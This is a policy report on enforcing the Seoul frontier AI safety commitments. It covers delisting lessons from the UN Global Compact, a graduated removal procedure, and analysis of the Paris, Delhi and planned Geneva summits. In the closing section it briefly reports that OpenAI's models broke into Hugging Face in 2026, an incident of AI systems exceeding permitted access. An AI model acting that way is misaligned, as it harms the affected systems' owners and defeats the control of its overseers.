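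By February 2012 the Compact had expelled 3,123 companies and still had more than 7,000 business members, according to 3BL Media's *UN Global Compact Has Expelled Over 3,000 Companies* (2012). In the second half of 2013 it expelled 107 companies, or 2 per cent of those due to report (UN Global Compact, 2014). In the second half of 2014 it expelled 372, or 10 per cent, which brought the total for that year to 657 (UN Global Compact, 2015).

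The 2013 figures also suggest that the Compact was slow to expel participants. Reports were due from 4,416 participants, and 2,605 companies submitted one. If those figures cover the same group, about 1,700 participants missed their deadline and kept their membership, at least temporarily. The Compact expelled participants only after two consecutive years without a report.

UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* lists 16,095 names, including charities and other organisations as well as companies. The Compact has expelled the city government of Seoul, whose entry in UN Global Compact's *Company Information* has the status "Delisted" and gives failure to report as the reason. The city's business agency has the milder status of "Non-Communicating", and its entry gives the deadline it missed, 21 September 2025. Both entries still show when the organisation joined, so the Compact can record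 a failure without deleting the record of the original commitment.

Under the UN Global Compact's *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), former members may no longer use the Compact's name or logo and may forfeit the money they have paid in. The policy separates removals for "integrity reasons", such as failing to report, from administrative removals, which members usually request. That distinction would be useful for the Seoul list, because a company that expects to be removed might resign first.

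#### Whether expulsion hurts

Investors seem to notice when a company misses its report. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, an event study, found that shares in companies marked as non-communicating returned an average of 1.6 per cent less over five trading days than investors would normally have expected. *Market Reactions to Firms Joining the UN Global Compact*, which examined 175 multinational companies, also found a negative reaction when a company failed to report.

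These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a penalty that takes little effort to impose, but they don't fully isolate the effect of the mark. Investors may suspect that a company too disorganised to write a report has other problems, and in that case its share price would fall even without the public mark. The finding also covers only the first stage of the penalties, and it can't apply to privately held companies or to a research body such as the Technology Innovation Institute.

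Evidence from human rights research is less encouraging. Engelen (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations*, found no stock-market effect when companies were publicly accused of violations. The study tested whether media coverage, a clear focus on blame or the involvement of campaign groups made a difference. Companies can dispute an accusation more easily than a missed deadline, which might explain the different results, though nobody has tested that explanation on AI pledges. If it is right, a plain mark such as "no framework published" would have more effect than a critical essay about a company's thresholds.

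*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* analysed 15,853 current and former business members of the Compact between 2000 and 2015. It found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than large or publicly traded ones, and late joiners were more likely to leave than early ones. Companies were less likely to leave if their country had a local network. *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* (Knudsen, 2011) found that countries whose companies invest heavily abroad had a lower share of delisted companies.

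The Compact therefore mostly loses marginal members, and it has thousands of others. Losing Mistral AI or Zhipu AI from a list of 20 would be much more noticeable. The finding about local networks also suggests that a phone call from a company's home institute could prevent some removals at almost no cost.

### A graduated procedure

The procedure below is a reconstruction that adapts the Compact's stages to summit pledges, and its time periods are placeholders. The troika of host governments would run it as part of keeping the register of pledges, using the institutes' records of missing documents and the verdicts from company reviews.

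| Step | When | Proof it needs | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | After a missed deadline, or after a review finds a clause broken | The institute's record that no document arrived, or the published verdict | Send the document, or explain why the clause does not apply |
| Time to correct | The next six months | None, but the company states what it will fix and by when | Ask once for three more months, with reasons |
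| Public mark | Six months after the notice | "Late": a dated search found no document. "Partial": the troika names the clause and what is missing | A one-page reply, published beside the mark |
| Suspension | 12 months after the notice | The same fault, still uncorrected on a fresh check | A hearing before an outside chair |
| Removal | 24 months after the notice | The full file, published except for confidential parts | An appeal within 30 days to three outsiders with no earlier role in the case |
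| Readmission | When the company applies | The missing document or repair, and one complete annual report | The same appeal, if the troika refuses |

A suspended company could not call itself a signatory or review other companies. A removed company would keep its entry, marked "removed", with the reason given. A host government would have to recuse itself from any case involving one of its own companies.

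This process is slow and would take two years to remove Mistral AI. If the troika had sent a notice on 10 February 2025, when the frameworks were due, the company would have been marked "late" that August and suspended in February 2026. It would be removed in February 2027, four months before the Geneva summit. Mistral AI could end the case at any time before then by publishing one document.

Giving companies time to correct is useful, though, because some late companies do catch up, as xAI and Nvidia did on METR's list. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, about when its six months would have run out. Removing xAI immediately would have punished it for a fault it was already fixing, and might have taken away one of its reasons to finish.

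A charge that a company failed to publish a document is easy to settle, because the company can refute it by sending a link. Broken promises about risk are much harder to prove, because the commitments are vague and the company holds most of the evidence. To show that a company continued work on a model it should have stopped, a reviewer needs the threshold, the test result, the state of the safeguards and the date of the decision. If the review panel can reach only a verdict of "unclear", the troika should publish that verdict and take no further action. But if the company withheld the records that would have settled the question, the troika could mark it "partial" for breaking its promise to report.

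### Three rules applied to the Seoul signatories

The grounds for removal matter more than the number of warnings. The table applies three possible rules as if governments had enforced them without giving companies time to correct violations. The first two rules use The Midas Project's findings from February 2025, which cover the original 16 companies. The third uses METR's list from December 2025, which covers all 20.

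| Ground for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Missing any component of the promise | 10 of 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI | 6 |
| A failing grade | 6 of 16, probably IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI | 10, probably Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI |
| No published framework | 8 of 20: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI | 12: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |

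The names in the middle row are an inference. The Midas Project's press release doesn't name the six companies that received an F, but METR lists six of the original signatories as having no framework that it counts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that six companies met the commitments, four partly complied and six fell short, which is consistent with this match. If the two groups of six are the same, Meta and xAI were two of the four that partly complied. The six companies that would stay on the list under the strictest rule would then come from the other eight with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI.

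Removing companies for missing any component would have cut the original list by almost two-thirds. It would also have given Meta, which had published a flawed framework, the same penalty as Mistral AI, which had published nothing. Companies that expect the same penalty in both cases have little reason to attempt a framework.

A rule based on grades distinguishes more finely between companies, but the result depends on who does the grading and when. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing overall grades to two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral AI. xAI had ranked fourth in the previous edition and fell to seventh. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did not fail, although it had published no framework. A rule that removed companies with failing grades would therefore remove xAI, which has a framework, and keep Z.ai, which doesn't. The pass mark is just as contentious.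 Axios reports that the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, so a rule that required a B would remove every signatory in the index. A pass mark of 55 per cent would fail all 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, since even their best practices combined would score only 54.

The third rule is the easiest to defend because anyone can check it, though IBM and Samsung could argue that the documents they have published should count. If they won, the rule would remove six companies and leave 14.

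Its effect on the makeup of the list is more worrying. Eleven of the 20 signatories are American. After the removals, nine of the remaining 12 would be American, and the other three would be from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list would lose all three Chinese companies and Mistral AI, the only signatory from the European Union. Zhang and colleagues point out that missing frameworks are not a specifically Chinese problem, but a Chinese official might doubt that after seeing the new list.

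The third rule would also let the most consequential failures pass. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would all stay on the list, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts" on their promises to pause. Cohere would stay too, although its framework, according to METR, contains no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development or deployment. Inflection AI could probably keep its place by publishing a framework with as little in it. This serious weakness is a reason for governments to limit what they claim for the list. The rule would still let them say that every listed company has published a framework, a modest but verifiable claim that the list doesn't currently guarantee.

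### Whether companies would still sign

The main objection to delisting is that it would discourage companies from signing and free those removed from their promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba never agreed to the Seoul commitments, so nobody can remove them from the list. Signing would bring either company brief good publicity, followed by years in which a government might publicly declare it in breach. Journalists can ask Mistral AI about its missing framework because the company promised to publish one. If it were removed from the list, it could reply that the commitments no longer applied.

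However, if companies are never removed from the list, those that do nothing get the same public credit as those that do the work. This reduces the value of the credit to all current and future signatories. A large number of signatures also suggests more progress than there has been, because some signatories have changed nothing. In the 2026 index, the two signatories without a framework did no better than comparable non-signatories, so removing inactive signatories would probably do little harm to safety.

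The Global Compact's experience gives some support to this reply. It expelled thousands of companies and still reported in 2015 that more were joining. This doesn't show that expulsions deter nobody, since membership might have grown faster without them. Joining the Compact also demands much less than stopping work on a profitable model. The rewards for joining may also differ by country. *Market Reactions to Firms Joining the UN Global Compact*, a study of 175 multinationals, found that investors reacted well when European companies joined and badly when American ones did. If the same is true of AI pledges, most of the Seoul signatories have less to gain from being on a list than the Europeans do, and so less to lose from removal.

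The reply seems stronger for missing documents than for disputed judgements. A company that means to publish a framework has little to fear from a rule that gives it two years and several warnings, and one that would refuse to sign because of the rule probably wasn't going to publish anyway. But even a careful company might fear being removed because an unfriendly assessor judged its framework inadequate. Governments should therefore begin by removing companies for missing documents, and add broken promises as grounds for removal only after the company reviews have produced a few years of credible verdicts.

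Drafters can fairly easily deal with the second part of the objection by stating that removal ends a company's right to call itself a signatory but leaves its earlier promises on the register as "not kept". The stocktake could continue to report on them. If a company resigned while a case was open, its status would be "withdrew under review", so that it couldn't avoid the finding by resigning shortly beforehand.

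None of this can bind the present signatories unless they agree, because they signed a text without penalties. But the UK and South Korea don't need permission to publish accurate information on a government website. They could list beside each company the date of its framework, or the words "none found" and the date of the search. They would have to give IBM and Samsung a chance to comment, and the British government might worry about its institute losing voluntary access to models. Even so, this would be a small step that captures much of the benefit of delisting without driving out the Chinese companies.

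### Milder and harsher penalties

Governments could also withhold benefits that companies value more than being listed on a website. Neither of the following penalties appears to have been proposed in detail for the AI summits.

The first thing a company could lose is its place at the next summit. Executives value the access to ministers, and a host can decide whom to invite without asking anyone. But an excluded company couldn't answer questions at the stocktake. The penalty would also fall only on companies that had signed, so Mistral AI might be shut out while DeepSeek, which promised nothing in Seoul, attended. And a host would sometimes have to turn away a company it is proud of. A better version would let the company attend but give it no speaking slot and no part in announcing new pledges until it had dealt with its old ones. That would be embarrassing enough, and it would stop the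 company from being praised for a new promise while an earlier one was overdue.

As a heavier penalty, a government could refuse to buy AI services from a company removed from the list, which would matter to IBM and Samsung and perhaps to Mistral AI. But with money at stake as well as reputation, companies would contest every finding, and volunteer experts following a six-step procedure would struggle to handle the disputes. Procurement rules in many countries also limit the reasons for which a government can exclude a bidder.

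A ministry could use the same leverage more simply by requiring every bidder for a contract involving a frontier model to have published a safety framework, whether or not the bidder had signed anything at a summit. Companies would then gain nothing by staying off the list. The ministry could also specify in the tender what the framework must contain, such as thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, to exclude thin documents that would satisfy a rule requiring only publication. The contract could require the supplier to follow its framework, so failing to do so would have ordinary legal consequences. Fining companies without such contracts would require legislation.

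## Why Paris and Delhi adopted no accountability mechanism

All the mechanisms described so far need a summit, or at least a host government, to adopt them. Since Seoul, governments have met in Paris in February 2025, when the companies' safety frameworks were due, and in Delhi a year later, by which time two nonprofits had shown which companies were late. They did not set up a way to pursue late companies at either summit. The evidence suggests that the hosts were more responsible for this than the United States, particularly in Paris, even though US representatives attacked the safety agenda both times.

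### What the two summits agreed

In Paris, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) mentions the Seoul commitments in half a sentence. The governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In a diplomatic text, to "note" something implies neither approval nor a promise to act. The governments also promise more work on AI transparency and on "the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the statement's only use of the word "risks".

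The last paragraph comes closer to providing for follow-up, as the governments look forward to four later events, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference, "to follow up on our commitments". "Our commitments" most naturally means the governments' own. None of the four events belongs to the AI summit series, whose next summit was to be in Delhi, and the statement gives them no task, format or date for reporting back.

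The Delhi text contains even less. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (18 February 2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk", and it doesn't mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. In the passage closest to the Seoul commitments, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". At the end, they look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but they set no date and name no one to check.

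On 19 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a separate set of company pledges, the New Delhi commitments. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the companies made two pledges. They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They will also strengthen the testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultural contexts.

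The companies listed in *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026) include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The usage findings are due "by the next AI Summit", and companies should report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima framework. Neither Nolan nor The Asia Group mentions any link to the Seoul commitments.

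| Part of a mechanism | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing new for companies | Nothing for companies | Two pledges; a deadline for the usage findings |
| Report | Four later events, with no reporting duty | None | Expected through channels such as the OECD form |
| Judge | None | None | None |
| Consequence | None | None | None |

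Neither summit adopted a mechanism for the Seoul commitments. It is slightly too strong to say that they adopted none for any commitments, because the New Delhi commitments have a deadline and a reporting channel. The OECD's current questionnaire, which covers both pledges, supports The Asia Group's account.

This is a limited start, though, because the OECD doesn't verify the answers and Meta has filed no report under its own name. The four Indian companies may not be able to file, since India is not an OECD member. The deadline also depends on the date of a summit, as Seoul's did.

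The wording would also make compliance hard to judge. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language pledge as the first of its kind but fear that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They report that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A company could run that single test, perhaps one translated from English, and claim to have strengthened its evaluations. They want independent evaluators and regular publication of detailed results, but neither Nolan nor The Asia Group describes a commitment to either.

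### How Paris left out the Seoul companies

France held no session on company pledges at the Paris summit, though a host can do so without mentioning them in the declaration. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report that the programme "excluded follow-up from companies" that had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks in time for Paris.

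The presentations still took place, in hotels around the city. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on company frameworks and emerging security threats away from the main venue. At the main venue, the organisers had put the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room.

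All three writers wanted the summits to stay focused on safety, and they were plainly angry. Campos and Touzet call the French summit a successful fundraiser. But the two accounts are consistent about what was missing from the programme, and the official statement gives no reason to doubt them.

France had greatly widened the summit's agenda. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. This was a reasonable choice for a summit with participants from more than 100 countries. Most of those countries have no company that builds frontier models, and their governments may care more about jobs or access to computing power than about the risk thresholds of 16 developers.

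A crowded agenda doesn't fully explain the omission, because "Trust in AI" was one of the five topics and could have included a session on safety frameworks. The tone of the event seems to have mattered too. Campos and Touzet describe banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh says delegates heard existential risk dismissed in much the same terms from the opening address onwards.

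#### The organisers' reasons

The closest thing to an official explanation is *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the two chairs of the summit's working group on governance. They are Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's IT ministry. The statement describes seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The working group wanted to agree on what needed governing before anyone designed a framework for it. It surveyed areas ranging from technical standards and competition to military use and the preservation of languages.

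The group also reviewed existing governance initiatives, relying on what the organisations behind them declared. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations".

That review covered initiatives by international bodies and coalitions, so it doesn't directly explain why France left the Seoul companies out. Still, the same reasoning would apply to companies' claims about their own safety, probably with more force. It is a respectable reason for not grading anyone but a poor one for not holding a session, since a host doesn't need the power to verify claims in order to ask a company to present a document it promised to publish. If the organisers thought nobody had the legitimacy to check such claims, the governments attending could have given somebody that legitimacy.

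France may also have had self-interested reasons. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI around the time of the summit, and asking the industry awkward questions would have clashed with that announcement. Mistral AI, a French company, also had no framework to present. No document or participant's account links either fact to the summit's programme, so this explanation is only an inference.

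#### What the United States wanted

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times reported on the first day that the United States had set conditions for the declaration, which was not to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If the report was right, France ignored most of these conditions. The final statement names the UN General Assembly twice and has a passage on AI, energy and the environment. It does not mention existential risk, but French organisers associated that topic with science fiction and would probably have left it out without American pressure. None of the reported conditions concerned the Seoul commitments.

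On the second day the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason.

The United Kingdom also refused, though it had more reason than anyone to raise the Seoul pledges, having obtained them together with South Korea. It said the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't address harder questions about national security. A complaint about missing follow-up would have fitted under the first objection, but the British explanation doesn't include one. A year later the UK endorsed the Delhi declaration, which has no section on global governance and doesn't mention national security.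 The British government's real objection to the Paris text doesn't seem to have been its neglect of the companies' Seoul pledges.

### What India put first in Delhi

India had helped to shape the Paris summit as co-chair, and it kept the broad agenda for New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, or "chakras", including access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in the summits' language from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

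The case for India's priorities is fairly strong. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended, attributes the shift to a widespread desire to benefit from AI and a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. Some of these concerns are about ordinary safety. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and rare in much of the West. A health test translated from English may not check whether a model can answer the questions Indian patients ask. A wrong answer could hurt someone this year, whereas many of the dangers in the Seoul text haven't happened yet.

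But India could have accepted this argument without dropping the earlier pledges. Seven of the companies that The Asia Group lists had also signed in Seoul, and their representatives were in Delhi to sign something new. India could have added a line reaffirming the old commitments, or asked the companies for a page on their progress. All seven had published safety frameworks by then, so the request would have been only mildly uncomfortable for them.

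It would have been harder for Mistral AI, which is missing from The Asia Group's list. The company's safety framework was a year overdue when its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote in Delhi. According to Nolan, he argued that every government and hospital needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI it relies on. Customers might also want to know when Mistral AI would turn off its own models, which is roughly what a safety framework should explain.

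Some who most disliked the Paris summit didn't want India to restore the old agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that combining extreme risks, faster adoption, inclusion and present harms in one meeting would weaken the results on all of them. He preferred separate channels for security risks, with technical experts and a focus on the most advanced models. That may be better policy, but the companies at Seoul had made their promises to a summit, and no separate channel existed to take over those promises.

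#### The American speech and the American signature

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that AI governance had to be local and that focusing on speculative risks protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned other governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

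That last phrase leaves little room for a summit mechanism, which would probably count as symbolic without a penalty and would count as a sacrifice with one. His point about incumbents has some merit, since large companies can afford paperwork that small ones can't. It applies less well to the Seoul commitments, which many incumbents made voluntarily and which bind nobody else.

The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the Delhi declaration. Brookings reads this as a possible opening for voluntary cooperation, citing the declaration's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the United States signed because the declaration contains no duty that an American official or company could breach.

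#### China signs but mostly stays away

China endorsed both declarations. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing AI risks. The Delhi summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" as a result, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A session on the Seoul commitments might therefore have lacked the Chinese signatories, none of which had published a framework. But that can't explain why there was no session, because several of the companies that had commitments to account for are American, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among those who attended.

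#### Accountability in the corridors

Attendees in Delhi were concerned about safety, but the summit's results did not reflect this. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, saw it as a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

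As in Paris, discussion of whether companies had kept their commitments seems to have taken place outside the official programme. New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*, a brief news item, describes a meeting that the group AI Safety Connect and the consultancy DGA Group organised after Vaishnaw's announcement. Participants pressed for more concrete action on risk assessment and accountability, and the meeting ended with a call for concrete commitments.

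### Whether any government proposed a mechanism

No government appears to have formally put forward any of the proposed mechanisms at either summit. The evidence for this is reasonably good for the last weeks of each negotiation but weak for the earlier stages.

The European Commission showed drafts of the Paris statement to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted a final version on 4 February. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, has the same half-sentence on Seoul as the adopted statement and contains no accountability mechanism. A January draft could have included a follow-up clause that was later removed, but no participant has described one.

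The outside proposals arrived while this was already under way. GovAI and the Oxford Martin researchers published theirs in early 2025, leaving governments little time to turn them into treaty-style language and find supporters. The Future of Life Institute issued its recommendations on 6 February. EU governments finished approving the statement at 7:09 that evening, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

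Late changes were still possible. In the 7 February version, governments stated that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the adopted text they only take note of discussions in international forums. The edit may be connected to Singh and Verdier's decision to keep their review private, though neither of them explains it. Someone evidently cared enough about this sentence to reopen an agreed text, which nobody seems to have done for the sentence about Seoul.

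The Delhi negotiation was also short, at least for the EU. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that on 15 January 2026, a month before the summit, the Council circulated the Commission's plan to take part. By 10 February governments had a revised draft, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). The text they endorsed differs from it only by a few corrections to the English. Any argument over follow-up must have happened before 10 February, if it happened at all.

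Civil society groups have asked for follow-up in general terms. For example, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* includes a recommendation headed "Take stock of commitments". But a nonprofit needs a delegation to propose its idea in a negotiation between governments, and there is no sign that any delegation did so.

### Which explanation fits both summits

Five explanations are worth comparing. They aren't exclusive, and the strength of the evidence differs a lot between them.

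| Explanation | Paris | Delhi | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host controlled the agenda | Strong | Strong | Official texts and commentaries, one by a participant; the hosts' motives are inference |
| The United States was opposed | Weak | Moderate | Speeches and lists of endorsers; that it would have blocked a mechanism is inference |
| Companies resisted | Unproven | Unproven | Inference from their interests |
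| Nobody owned the Seoul pledges | Moderate | Strong | Official texts, and the organisers' remark about legitimacy |
| There was no text ready to adopt | Moderate | Weak | Dates and contents of the proposals; their effect is inference |

#### The host and the United States

The host's control over the agenda explains the most, because the host could have arranged the easiest form of follow-up without anyone else's agreement. GovAI had asked for little more than company updates at each summit. France could have given the companies that presented in hotels a two-hour session in the Grand Palais. India could have asked for updates at Prime Minister Modi's roundtable with several chief executives, held the day it announced the new pledges. Both governments chose to cover other subjects at their summits.

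The host's influence is harder to separate from American influence, because the host and the US administration changed at nearly the same time. Seoul took place under President Biden, and Paris three weeks after President Trump's return to office. The working group's timetable is some evidence that France was moving away from the Bletchley agenda before the US asked other countries to. If the group's seven months ended around the summit, it started in about July 2024, well before the US election, and Singh and Verdier say it took a broad view of governance.

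The list of endorsers is better evidence. France published a statement that covered the United Nations, the environment and inclusion, and the United States didn't sign it. France may have hoped until a late stage that it would. But France was prepared to risk an American refusal over those subjects, and could have taken the same risk for the Seoul pledges if it had cared about them as much.

In Delhi the American position probably counted for more. India wanted, and got, a declaration that both the United States and China would sign. The United States might well have refused to sign if the declaration had included a paragraph on monitoring companies, more than half of them American. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on 20 February, which gave it another reason to avoid a quarrel that week. But American pressure explains only the declaration.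 The New Delhi commitments were an agreement with companies, and American companies accepted a deadline and a reporting channel in them without any public objection from Kratsios, so India could have tried the same for the Seoul commitments.

American opposition may also have discouraged governments from proposing a mechanism in the first place. With so many of the signatories based in the United States, a government considering a proposal could easily have concluded that it wasn't worth the effort. That would explain why nobody submitted one, but it would be nearly impossible to prove.

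#### What the companies did

A cynical explanation is that companies resisted accountability. By The Midas Project's count, most of the original signatories had fallen short of their commitments when the Paris summit opened, which gave them a clear motive to avoid discussing the subject in front of ministers. Seven technology companies also sat in the Paris working group on governance, where they could have argued against follow-up.

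There is no evidence that companies lobbied to keep accountability off the programme. Singh and Verdier don't report what individual members wanted, and neither RUSI commentary describes such lobbying. If anything, the hotel meetings suggest that some companies were willing to talk. The companies with the best frameworks would have gained from a comparison.

The Delhi summit showed that companies will accept some follow-up when a commitment is easy to keep. Publishing aggregated usage data takes a developer little effort and may be good advertising. Clause IV of the Seoul commitments, by contrast, could stop a developer from selling its best model. Companies might have seriously resisted a proposal to check compliance with that clause, but neither host made one.

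#### Pledges without an owner

The texts suggest that no one was responsible for the pledges. The governments noted them in the Paris declaration and didn't mention them in the Delhi one. Of the two governments that had obtained the pledges, South Korea endorsed both declarations, while the UK rejected the Paris declaration, giving reasons unrelated to the pledges, and endorsed the Delhi one. The British government was still adding names to its list of signatories to the pledges days before the Paris summit, and it could have sent the French organisers that list and asked for an hour on the programme.

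This explains why the hosts faced such small consequences for leaving the subject out. A body responsible for the subject might still have failed to get it included. If a secretariat had written to Paris in the autumn of 2024 to ask for a session, France could have refused. But an official would have had to give a reason, and the companies and other governments would have known about the refusal several months before the summit.

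If the people running a summit working group felt they lacked the legitimacy to verify what international organisations told them, they were unlikely to challenge Meta or Mistral AI without a mandate, which only the participating governments could have given them.

#### The missing draft

The proposals published before the Paris summit described the purpose of a stocktake and who might organise it, but included no draft clause that a delegation could copy into the declaration. Such a clause would have helped, because diplomats rarely invent a procedure in the last weeks before a summit. Its absence seems a fair excuse for adopting no mechanism in February 2025, when the ideas were a few weeks old.

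The lack of a draft is a much weaker explanation for Delhi. Governments had had a year to write a page on company follow-up, and India showed that a host can produce a text for companies when it wants one. The New Delhi commitments cover two subjects that India cared about, and at least 11 companies agreed to them in time for the summit. The lack of a draft on follow-up seems to be more a result of no government having asked for one than a separate obstacle.

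## Getting a mechanism adopted at the 2027 summit in Geneva

The hosts' choices explain most of what happened in Paris and Delhi, so the Swiss government's plans matter more than anyone else's. It will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, back to back with the UN's annual AI for Good conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Swiss officials have spoken encouragingly about continuity between summits, but none of them appears to have promised a session on what companies did about their earlier pledges.

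### What the Swiss government wants

Switzerland's most promising statements are about the summit series as a whole. At a workshop in May 2026, its communications office said it wanted continuity for the summits' outcomes and was considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The more than 65 participants, from five regions, asked for much of what a stocktake needs: a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines, reviews between summits, and some independent monitoring. In July, Swiss officials said they would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits and make "stable and effective processes" for discussing AI governance a key priority, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). These statements are more supportive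 than the Paris declaration, in which governments only noted the Seoul pledges.

Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, seems less interested in checking on companies. In July he said that the industry should certify companies for good practice, and that he would regret it if the summit ended up focusing on AI's risks. He added that the United States would not wait for Switzerland and then follow its recommendations (cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*). In September he told an industry forum in Bern that he wanted a joint declaration, which governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that he would otherwise let companies set their own standards for trustworthy AI. Planning to develop the declaration further is useful because it gives the next host a reason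 to review it, but the declaration he described would be between governments, not companies.

At the same forum, Rösti said his main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). France had similar ambitions in Paris. The plan for companies to discuss positive uses of the technology at parallel events, reported by cash.ch, is also a little worrying. In Paris, the sessions on safety frameworks took place in hotels.

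Some of the summit's planning papers are public, including 2025 drafts by the communications and foreign ministries in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). In their December 2025 budget, officials set aside 575,000 francs for communication and visibility, 85,000 for about five working groups, and nothing for work after the summit. The working groups matter despite their small budget, because officials wanted them to produce declarations or agreements before the summit. Under the drafts, sponsors who pay at least 250,000 francs would get a panel seat in the official programme. The drafts list IBM among the companies that had expressed interest in taking part or giving support. IBM signed the Seoul commitments but has no safety framework that METR counts.

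An expression of interest is not a contract. The government has since ruled that sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit* (2026). The organisers should still keep sponsors out of the planning of any session on pledges. The person to persuade is probably Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025 and became the government's delegate for the summit in August. She directs the overall preparations and helps define the summit's themes.

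### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind

Rösti gave his September speech two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several technology executives had called for slower development just days before the speech, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. He told Blick that he didn't want to stifle innovation and that it was good the companies were building in some protection themselves. If anything, the pauses seem to have confirmed his view that companies can restrain themselves.

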